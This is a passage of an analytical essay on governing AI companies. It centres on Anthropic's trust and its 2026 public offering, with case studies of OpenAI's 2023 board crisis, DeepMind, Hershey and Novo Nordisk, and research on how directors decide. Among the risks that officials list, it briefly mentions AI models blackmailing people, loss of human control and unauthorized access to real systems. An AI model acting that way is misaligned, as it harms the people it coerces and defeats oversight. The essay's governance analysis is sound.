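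Such technical questions may soon matter a great deal. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, the core of its business plan. According to his summary, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Somebody will have to decide how much of the AI systems' work people should still check, and how thoroughly.

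The trustees' main job is to choose the board, so they could leave this to expert directors. But the directors they have chosen so far made their careers running companies.

### How a mission wears away

A company can abandon its mission without anyone breaking a rule. Hart and Zingales call one version of this "amoral drift". In their account, a bidder plans to make more money from a company by having it do more damage, so it offers shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder knows that their own shares will not decide the result, so they feel no responsibility for it and sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and adopt the damaging strategy before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe, sometimes wrongly, that they have a legal duty to maximize the share price.

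Anthropic is well protected against this kind of takeover, because no bidder on the stock market can buy the founders' majority of the general vote or the trust's board seats. Roberto Tallarita, who wrote the critique of stakeholder governance with Bebchuk, was the first to apply the idea of drift to AI companies, in a December 2023 article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. They weakened ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". A company that depends on scarce researchers and enormous computing power cannot easily defy either group. The chapter's example is OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft and employees who threatened to leave got Sam Altman reinstated.

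An engineer who holds $5 million of Anthropic stock loses $500,000 if a delayed release lowers the price by 10%, while a trustee loses nothing. Even without a vote, the engineer can threaten to join a competitor. Anthropic's employees have also gained formal power since the chapter appeared in March 2025, through their possible vote on the trust's designated seat and, on Mowshowitz's reading, their part in the override.

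Employees do not always push for profit. Some joined Anthropic because of its mission, and staff who test models may see a danger before any director does. The chapter convincingly identifies where pressure for profit could come from, but it does not show that Anthropic's employees would apply it.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public campaign against the company on November 18, the day before its shares began trading. The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, made three charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports. It said that Anthropic

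- warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage,
- weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and
- lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Drift would look much like these acts, none of which would obviously breach the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit or require a shareholder vote. But the change to the pause commitments could also have been sensible, because a company that pauses alone may protect nobody if its rivals carry on. The same policy could result from an honest change of mind or from giving in to commercial pressure. It would be stronger evidence of drift if Anthropic's changes nearly always made its commitments easier to keep, but a list compiled by its opponents is not enough to establish whether they did.

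### Trustees who choose trustees

Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees, and trustees have elected their colleagues since then. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a distinguished choice, as a former justice of California's Supreme Court and the sitting president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026), but the public had no say in his appointment or in who would replace him when he left within the year.

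Fried and Reiter call such trustees "self-appointed" in their paper's abstract, which LexBlog reproduces. One can object to self-appointment even if the trustees decide well, because the trust's purpose concerns all of humanity and hardly anyone can vote a trustee out.

Trustees do face one regular check, since their colleagues decide each year whether to reappoint them. This might remove a trustee who never reads the papers. It is less likely to work when the trustees make the same mistake, such as trusting the company's managers too much.

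*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-controlled companies that gives reasons both for and against the trustees' one-year terms. Such companies seem to do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from managers, and a trustee on a one-year term has little time to grow loyal to managers. But the companies also seem to do better when those directors think of themselves almost as owners. Trustees who serve only briefly are unlikely to feel that way, and at least five of the nine known trustees have already left.

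The courts offer a narrower check, since the trust agreement lets only the company and some large stockholders enforce it. The chapter calls this "curious" because stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company but presumably would not sue "lax trustees who permit unsafe but profitable strategies". Stockholders could expect to profit from the dangerous release in the earlier example, and the outsiders it endangered could not sue. Enforcement therefore works best against trustees who are too cautious, which undermines the trust's purpose.

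### What officials and campaigners asked for

Just before the offering, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico, all Democrats, wrote to Dario Amodei and Anthropic's board. According to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑* (2026), a Chinese news report, they wanted the company to do the following before its shares began trading:

- explain how it would manage the existential risks it had warned about, including loss of human control, blackmail by AI models and unauthorized access to real systems,
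- give shareholders a real way to hold its leaders to account, set a clear end date for the founders' special rights and disclose more about how the trust works, and
- commit to publishing reports on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, liquidity, debt payments and profitability.

The officials have public jobs, but their second request, a firm end date for the founders' rights, would mainly help investors. Maryland's comptroller, Brooke Lierman, spoke of the retirement savings of teachers, firefighters and police officers. The end date would give public shareholders more influence over three directors, and those shareholders might care less about outsiders than the founders do. Disclosure about the trust would help everyone, including people who want a stronger trust.

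The requested reports on delays could either reduce investors' anger or increase it. If Anthropic had told investors that waiting three months might cost $2 billion, they would have less reason to feel deceived when directors chose to wait, but they would also have a specific loss to object to.

New Mexico's treasurer, Laura Montoya, called the requests a minimum and said every AI company should meet such standards before selling shares to the public. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had gone further, urging Anthropic to pause its plans for an offering until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Letters from public officials can embarrass a company but are not legally binding, and the offering went ahead in November.

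*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the centerpiece of the Center for AI Safety's campaign, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI, using safety as branding and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

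The signatories asked readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". They did not propose a law, name a regulator or mention the trust, possibly because the coalition was so broad. It included the heads of PauseAI's global and US organizations, which campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These signatories would probably disagree about what a regulator should do.

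Oliver Hart also signed the statement. He and Zingales had suggested ways a founder might protect her company from amoral drift, including shares with unequal votes and a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic has something close to both. Hart's signature shows that a leading theorist of the problem is not reassured by the company as a whole, but the statement concerns the company's conduct rather than its structure, so signing it does not show that he thinks these devices have failed.

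### Leaving the job to public authorities

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, stresses that external regulation remains important for balancing the benefits and risks of corporate AI, and warns against letting corporations undermine it (Strine, 2025).

Public rules have several advantages over a trust at one company. If a law required every developer to run the same safety test, a careful company would not lose customers to rivals that skipped it. A law could also let victims sue. Voters can replace the politicians who write the rules, and courts can review what regulators do.

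Supporters of a trust can reply that laws take time. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the new members do not take their seats until January, and the party had no comprehensive AI policy. Trustees can replace a director without waiting for Congress. Hart and Zingales add that governments cannot perfectly regulate all the damage companies do, so what directors want will still matter after a law passes.

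The trust's slowness in filling vacancies weakens the argument from speed. A trust can act quickly, but no deadline requires it to. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and neither had a successor when *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* appeared in March 2025.

The trustees may also act often and quietly. The clearest account of OpenAI's safety committee delaying a model comes from Zico Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit, and without the lawsuit outsiders might never have heard it. Anthropic's trustees could have had similar successes. This reply is reasonable, but the public would have to accept the trustees' influence without seeing evidence of it, which will not reassure people who already think the trustees answer to no one.

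A law and a trust can work together. Strine discusses both the case for regulation and how companies' internal governance might adapt. A law might set the minimum, such as which tests a developer must run, while trustees press the company to do more where the law has gaps or is out of date. Anthropic has its own reason to want public rules if, as Mowshowitz thinks, it will slow frontier development only when the whole industry does. But if the Center for AI Safety is right about Anthropic's lobbying, the company has been weakening the rules that would let it slow down.

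### Stronger trustees or more accountable ones

Many ways of making the trustees stronger would also make them harder to control. Stein-Perlman recognized this and did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible. He thought other people might need to step in if it collapsed or did something illegitimate. An override can protect against bad trustees, but how well it does so depends on who holds it.

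| Possible change | Effect on the trustees' strength | Effect on their accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the override | Stronger, because nobody could threaten to end the trust | Weaker, because bad trustees would be harder to stop |
| Give trustees a veto over releases | Stronger | Weaker, unless someone could review their decisions |
| Lengthen their terms | Probably stronger, because they would have more time to learn | Weaker, because colleagues would have fewer chances to drop them |
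| Let public shareholders dismiss them | Weaker when safety costs money | Stronger, but only toward investors |
| Publish the trust agreement | Slightly stronger if the terms protect them well | Stronger, because outsiders could see when trustees fell short |
| Let someone sue on the public's behalf | Stronger against managers who want them to stay quiet | Stronger |

The last two changes largely avoid the conflict. Publishing the agreement would address Stein-Perlman's main complaint and meet part of the state officials' second request, and it would do Anthropic little harm if the terms are good.

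Letting someone sue on the public's behalf would address the lopsided enforcement. The terms of Anthropic's trust could name an enforcer with no shares and a duty to challenge trustees who neglect safety, much as state attorneys general can challenge the OpenAI Foundation. Trustees under pressure to allow a release could then point out that they might have to defend their inaction in court. But an enforcer can act only when trustees breach the trust's terms, and terms that cover both stockholders' financial interests and the long-term benefit of humanity give trustees a lot of room to do nothing.

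## What happened when such bodies opposed investors or managers

Four episodes show what can happen when power over a company is contested. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and took him back five days later. Managers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent years asking for an independent legal structure and never got one. The Hershey Trust tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company in 2002 and gave up within two months. In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the board of Novo Nordisk, the drug company it controls, within a few weeks.

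### What OpenAI's board could do and what it knew

In November 2023, the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the for-profit subsidiary that sold its models. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not. Investors could not remove any of the six, and four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

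Microsoft had considerable power over OpenAI despite having no seat on this board. It had committed $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power. Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that May, reported that Microsoft also had a license to sell OpenAI's technology and a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting its commercial use.

McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors came to doubt what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, gave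 a slightly different account, in which an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things".

### The case against Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples (TechYes, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors described under oath a pattern of behavior involving his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. Toner said no single act had led to the decision.

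Some details came out at the trial. Field and Lopatto (2026) list Altman's failure to be fully open about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund, and a dispute over Toner's seat on the board. Toner had published an article criticizing OpenAI in October 2023. Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, but the director denied saying so.

Much of the written evidence came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever prepared at the independent directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his answers. He said he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

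Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had checked little of what she told him. The memo said, for example, that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also said Altman had lied about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

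The accusations may still be true. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other. But the directors had not tested the evidence before they fired him. Toner testified that they never heard Altman's or Brockman's side. They also did not consult Microsoft, other investors or customers.

The four directors kept their discussions secret because Altman might otherwise have persuaded one of them to change sides, and three votes would not have been enough to remove him. As a result, nobody outside the boardroom was ready to defend the decision when it became public.

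### Five days in November

The four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman on Friday, November 17. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company with Altman. McCauley and other directors heard that the two men were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he could not get a straight answer from the directors about their reasons. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by November 18 he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for the people leaving OpenAI. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. Nadella told the court he had wanted to stop them from founding or joining a rival.

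Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino. Microsoft's job offer made the threat believable. An engineer who resigned in protest would normally risk her income and lose her colleagues, but with the offer she could expect to be doing much the same work with the same people a few days later. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and gave Altman far more leverage.

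The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. A charity that exists to make AI safe could reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. But by then, letting the company collapse would not have stopped the work. The researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, which already had a license to the technology and had no duty to the nonprofit's mission.

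Toner testified that OpenAI's board discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive. She considered this worth discussing among a set of difficult options. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", as Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

Five days after the dismissal, the board voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever voted for it because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Nadella acknowledged that he had vetoed some proposed new directors and approved others. He said he had suggested "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think safety was the problem.

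### What the testimony added

The testimony points mainly to a breakdown of trust between OpenAI's board and Altman, although early accounts often treated his dismissal as a quarrel about how fast to develop AI. Safety still mattered, because directors cannot judge whether a model is safe if they do not trust what they are told about it. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe AI.

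The trial also revealed why some people signed the staff letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she expected the alternative to be a move to Microsoft, where she thought people would care even less about safety, according to a trial report on SarkariForms. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she backed his return because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever also signed. These three, at least, signed because they thought it would help save the company, so their signatures are little evidence of whether Altman deserved his job.

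Money could have influenced other signatories. Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the crisis began, according to another TechYes article (2026), though he testified that he had not worried about losing his equity.

The old board formally appointed the new one, as Altman and Bret Taylor, who now chairs the OpenAI Foundation, both stressed. The directors kept their votes and used them to dismiss Altman, then to bring him back and choose successors whom Microsoft would accept. Altman said in a podcast quoted by California Insider that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work".

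These witnesses were describing events more than two years old, and they often had reputations or fortunes at stake. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, but his suit concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the directors were right about Altman.

Jesse Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seems to have harmed it, since the directors who cared most about safety left and leading researchers followed. OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, after Sutskever left in May 2024. This fits Fried's argument, but the directors had no safe alternative. If their suspicions were correct, keeping Altman would have meant overseeing a company whose chief executive misled them. A slower process, with firsthand evidence and a successor the staff respected, might have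 worked better than either keeping him or removing him as they did.

The clearest lasting effect was on investors. Fortune (2025) reported that they told Altman they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their money again. The structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025 kept the nonprofit's control over appointments but made the chief executive harder to dismiss.

### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

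DeepMind's founders wanted power similar to what OpenAI's directors failed to use. Google bought their company in 2014 and covered its large losses. According to The Verge, the founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Their proposals included a legal structure like a nonprofit's and, as Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, a partial spinout.

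DeepMind's talks with Google about gaining more autonomy lasted for years. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended them, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month in an article quoted by Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's leaders failed to win independence from Google because they lacked votes and money. They ran the laboratory, so a lack of information can't explain the failure. Google could refuse without immediate loss, and DeepMind could not pay its own bills. Its researchers could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's later did, but no such threat became public.

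DeepMind's founders might have done better to make independence a condition of the sale in 2014, when Google still needed their consent. Once Google had paid for full control, it had much less reason to give some of it back. Anthropic set up its trust while its founders were still bargaining with future investors, who could decline to buy shares but would know about the arrangement if they bought them.

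DeepMind's position has since weakened further. Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026, during a restructuring that followed delayed models and prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google said Hassabis was taking an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. The engineers spoke anonymously and may have misread the reasons, but DeepMind had no independent board to examine the change and object.

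### The Hershey Trust tries to sell

Unlike DeepMind's managers, the Hershey Trust had voting control of its company. In 2002 it controlled 77% of the votes at Hershey Foods and owned 31% of the common stock, according to CBS News. Its only beneficiary was a school for nearly 1,300 disadvantaged children.

On July 25, the school's trust announced that it was looking for a buyer for Hershey. About 58% of the trust's assets were in Hershey stock, The Independent reported. The trustees said their duty was to reduce the risk of holding so much in one company. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury together offered about $10.2 billion.

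The trust had good information and publicly gave a respectable reason to sell. Residents, workers and the school's former students still opposed the sale because they feared that a buyer would close factories. Opposition was so strong that the trust's executive director, Robert Vowler, hired guards for his home, according to PRovoke Media.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked the local court that supervises charitable trusts to stop the sale. He argued that it would cause "irreparable harm" to a town where about 6,200 people worked for the company, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. The judge issued a temporary injunction in early September. Fisher was running for governor at the time, and Chief Marketer notes that he had himself proposed the previous year that the trust diversify.

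The trust appealed, but on September 17 its board voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. Vowler said the decision was financial. Wrigley's offer was partly in its own stock, which would not have spread the risk as the trust wanted, and the rival offer was too low. He also admitted that the attorney general's case was "in the back of people's minds", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*. Both explanations are probably true, because a trust that might never get permission to sell has less reason to bargain for a better offer.

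Hershey's shares fell 13% on the news, cutting the value of the trust's own holding by between $400 million and $500 million, although part of the lost value had come from hopes of a takeover. Other shareholders lost the chance to sell at a high price and had no say.

The judge later dismissed the injunction as moot, but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. OpenAI's foundation now has a similar duty in California. In Hershey's case, the attorney general sided with people who were not the trust's beneficiaries. An attorney general can therefore use the power to stop a charity from neglecting its mission to block actions that its trustees think the mission requires.

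### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy. In 2025 the company's share price fell and it replaced its chief executive. The foundation also wanted to change the board.

Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors* explains that Novo Nordisk's directors agreed the board needed some new skills but wanted to keep continuity, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted a much larger change. The chair, Helge Lund, said the two sides had failed to "reach a common understanding" about how quickly and how much to change the board, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*.

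On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lund and six other directors would not stand in a special election. The five who stayed were four employee representatives and Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not count as independent. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) published its own list of candidates the same day. The public dispute ended on November 14, when shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

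The seven directors left without a vote because they knew the foundation had enough votes to remove them. The foundation was also well informed, because Sørensen had once run the company. He now chairs both the foundation and the company, according to BioSpace. This gives him better information, but it also means he judges his own work, as do the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards.

No public official went to court, and no rival offered to hire the staff. The foundation also supported the new chief executive's restructuring plan, so it did not have to fight management to defeat the board. Investors who disliked the change could sell their shares, but selling would not have given them the company's patents or factories.

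### Why the same kind of power produced different results

| Case | Power on paper | Information | Who could retaliate | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Directors could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not remove them | Poor, and dependent on managers | Employees and Microsoft | Altman |
| DeepMind, until 2021 | None without Google's consent | Good | Google, as owner and source of money | Google |
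| Hershey, 2002 | 77% of the votes | Good | The attorney general, with local support | Opponents of the sale |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Most of the votes | Good | Nobody with comparable power | The foundation |

Having votes that nobody could cancel was not enough by itself to prevail against investors or managers. OpenAI's directors had such votes and still lost. The votes worked for the Novo Nordisk Foundation because its opponents had no other way to hurt it. At Hershey, a court could temporarily stop the trust from using its votes to sell the company, which came close to cancelling them.

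The departure of key staff is the most worrying threat for an AI company. Much of OpenAI's value in 2023 lay in what several hundred people knew, and Microsoft was ready to employ them all. Anthropic's trust holds votes like the Novo Nordisk Foundation's, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, depends heavily on what its staff know. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, Amazon or Google could make an offer like Microsoft's, since both already supply Anthropic with computing power. If Anthropic's staff do share the override with the founders, the two groups could also end the trust's power without anybody resigning.

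The trust would take less risk by replacing a director than by replacing the chief executive, because few engineers would change jobs over a board member they had never met. Its ordinary power to replace directors is therefore more usable than the events at OpenAI suggest, but it is unclear whether those directors could win a dispute with a popular founder.

OpenAI's board might have lost even if it had explained why it fired Altman. A fuller account would have given Nadella and the employees something to weigh against Altman's version, but Murati and Sutskever knew the accusations better than almost anybody, and both ended up supporting his return. Hershey's trustees gave a clear reason and also lost. Explaining a decision publicly probably helps when people are undecided about the facts, and helps much less when they accept the facts but expect to lose their jobs.

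Preparation may matter more. The Novo Nordisk Foundation named its candidates on the day the dispute became public, so employees and investors knew who would take over. OpenAI's directors were still considering a merger with a competitor after they dismissed Altman. Their plan also depended on thousands of decisions by other people, including whether employees would keep working, and they had consulted hardly any of those people.

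### How little four cases can prove

Only one of the four bodies got what it wanted. Even if these four cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 80%. The sample also favors disputes that became public. The early conflicts at Ben & Jerry's stayed private, and a list like this one would leave out any trustees who won an argument privately.

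The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Novo Nordisk's foundation had votes, a plan, good information and no dangerous opponent, so we cannot tell from its success which of these it needed. The foundation was also trying to revive the business, while Hershey's trustees wanted a safer investment for a school. Neither body gave up profit to protect the public, which is the decision Anthropic designed its trust to influence.

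Winning a dispute is also a poor measure of whether a decision was good. The foundation's victory does not show that its new directors will run Novo Nordisk better than the old ones. At Hershey, the town avoided the sale it feared, but the school's money remained concentrated in Hershey stock, which made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments by 2016. The Harvard law professor Robert Sitkoff told Fortune (2016) that this exposed money meant for needy children to "needless risk".

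## Evidence from other boards

Most of what boards do never leads to a public dispute. Researchers have studied this less visible work by questioning directors, running experiments on people who must justify their decisions, and reading the minutes of private meetings. Others have compared companies whose directors answer partly to workers or to a foundation with companies whose directors answer only to shareholders. Too few AI developers have such boards for a similar comparison, but these studies test several assumptions behind the arguments for and against a trust.

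### How Swedish directors resolved five dilemmas

Sweden is a good place to study whether directors think differently when shareholders did not choose them. Unions there can appoint two directors at companies with more than 25 employees and three at companies with more than 1,000, though never a majority. These directors owe the company the same legal duties as the other directors, much as a trust-elected director does in Delaware.

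For *Shareholders and Stakeholders* (2011), Adams, Licht and Sagiv sent a questionnaire to all 1,372 resident directors of Sweden's 288 listed companies and to the companies' 424 chief executives and deputies. They received replies from 502 directors, including 127 union appointees, and from 126 executives.

The questionnaire described hypothetical cases, because board minutes rarely record how each director voted. Four of the five cases came from real lawsuits, with the names removed. In one, the owner of a baseball stadium refused to install lights for night games because they might harm the neighborhood, even though this cost the company money. In another, a newspaper publisher that was closing down wanted to pay its staff more than it legally owed them. Directors rated on a six-point scale how much they agreed with the choice that favored shareholders and with the choice that favored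 the other side.

When shareholders' interests conflicted with employees', the union appointees sided with employees, while the other directors and the executives sided with shareholders. When the conflict was with consumers or the local community, all three groups sided with shareholders on average, though the union appointees did so by a smaller margin.

Adams and colleagues combined most of the answers into an index of how strongly each person favored shareholders. Personal values explained 21% of the variation. People who cared more about power, achievement and independence favored shareholders more, while those who cared more about "universalism" (the welfare of all people and of nature) favored them less. Whether someone was a union appointee explained another 16%. The published coefficients imply that union appointees scored much lower than other directors with the same values, by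 about one point on the six-point index.

This result supports the idea that different electors produce different directors. It is less encouraging for a trust, because union appointees represent a specific group of people they know, and a trust that acts for humanity has no such group. The people an AI accident might hurt are more like the stadium's neighbors, and even the union appointees sided with shareholders against those neighbors. A trust would therefore have to rely more on choosing people with the right values.

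Owning shares made no detectable difference to directors' answers once Adams and colleagues had accounted for values and role. However, for most directors, the researchers knew only whether they held shares in a company on whose board they sat, not how many. The finding is weak evidence about someone with most of their wealth in one AI company, but it suggests that a lack of shares doesn't guarantee much concern for outsiders.

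The fifth case was about which of two philosophies the company should post on its website. All three groups preferred a promise to serve many stakeholders over a promise to put shareholders first. The ordinary directors and executives rated the broader promise just under 4 on average and the narrower one about 3. But many of the same people had favored shareholders in the concrete disputes. A company's stated mission is therefore weak evidence of how its directors will vote, which is a reason for caution about public benefit corporations too.

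Directors can lose money, friendships or a board seat over a real vote, but they risk nothing by answering a questionnaire. Nearly two-thirds of the directors did not reply, and they may have held different views from those who did. The survey also covered only one country.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholderism Around the World* (2025) describes how Adams and Licht repeated the study with 1,100 directors from 55 countries, who served at companies in 23 countries. Directors' values again predicted their answers, as did the culture they grew up in. Directors who had grown up outside their company's home country were more sympathetic to stakeholders than local directors were. Whether the country had a common-law or civil-law tradition made no significant difference.

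Adams and Licht conclude that rewriting directors' duties may have a limited effect. If they are right, a trust's power to choose directors should matter more than a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. But a legal tradition is much broader than a company's charter, so their survey does not directly test whether that duty changes how directors think.

### When expecting questions improves a judgment

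Directors might also decide differently because they expect trustees to question them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (2017) that it almost always influences decisions, but not always for the better. It can make people defend what they already believe more stridently, or adopt the views of whoever will judge them.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability helps. It concludes that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about getting a particular result.

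Timing and whether people know their audience's opinions explain much of the difference. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), people who knew their audience's views and had not committed themselves tended to move toward those views. Those who did not know the audience's views were more likely to examine their own reasoning for weaknesses, and those who had already committed themselves looked for arguments in their own defense.

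If Anthropic's trustees wanted its directors to think harder about releasing a new model, they would do better to ask before the vote how the directors planned to weigh the test results. If they asked for an explanation afterward, they would probably hear a defense of the vote. The trustees would also do better to keep their own opinions private, because if they announced that they favored a delay, directors could please them by voting for one without studying the risks.

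A safety expert with well-known views, such as Paul Christiano at the OpenAI Foundation, would find it difficult to keep them private in this way. His presence could still improve decisions if other directors conformed to his opinion and he was right, but they would conform just as readily if he were wrong.

Professional experience also affects how people respond to accountability. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which advertising professionals made predictions with the help of market research. Expecting to justify their predictions led account staff to give the research more weight and creative staff to give it less. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. A board questioned by trustees might likewise become more confident without making better decisions, and a director who was once a finance chief might respond to the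 questions quite differently from one who is a scientist.

### Fear of blame and conflicting audiences

Extra caution can do harm when a new product would save lives. In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. They examined how the answers depended on the drug's likely benefits and side effects, whether it was already on sale, and whether people felt accountable for their decision.

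People were especially unwilling to accept a drug's risks when it was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. If a drug not yet on sale carried a moderate or high risk, accountable people were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They thought about the problem in more complex ways but still avoided deciding.

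Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to two tendencies that reinforce each other. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they fear being blamed by identifiable people whom a change would hurt. Suppose an AI model that gives medical advice would save 1,000 lives and cause 100 deaths. The families of the 100 could blame the board, while many of the 1,000 would never know the model had saved them. A board that feared blame might reject the model.

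The same board might be too relaxed about a dangerous model already on sale, because withdrawing it would upset customers who relied on it. Trustees would therefore need to ask about existing products as well as new ones.

In the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of catastrophe, fear of blame would rightly push directors toward delay, but perhaps only weakly. Nobody can identify the victims of an unlikely catastrophe in advance, so directors may fear blame less for the risks that Anthropic designed its trust to address.

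Even the drug judgments may not have been mistakes. Tetlock and Boettger point out that a choice can look irrational in one ethical framework and reasonable in another. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has a reason to keep a risky drug off the market. The experiment was also hypothetical, so no participant faced a lawsuit or a competitor.

A board that answers to two audiences also has to deal with disagreement between them. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) studied this problem in *Coping with Accountability Cross-Pressures* and distinguished easy ways of evading a decision, such as delaying it or leaving it to others, from the harder work of seeking a complex compromise. People are evidently capable of both, though critics of a trust expect evasion and its supporters hope for compromise.

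At Anthropic, the director in the trust's "designated" seat is the most likely to feel such pressure, because employees may get a vote on appointing or removing that director. If the trustees wanted to delay a release and the staff wanted to go ahead, this director would have a reason to please both. The director might ask for another month of testing, either as a sensible compromise or to avoid voting, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

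### How often boards refuse a chief executive

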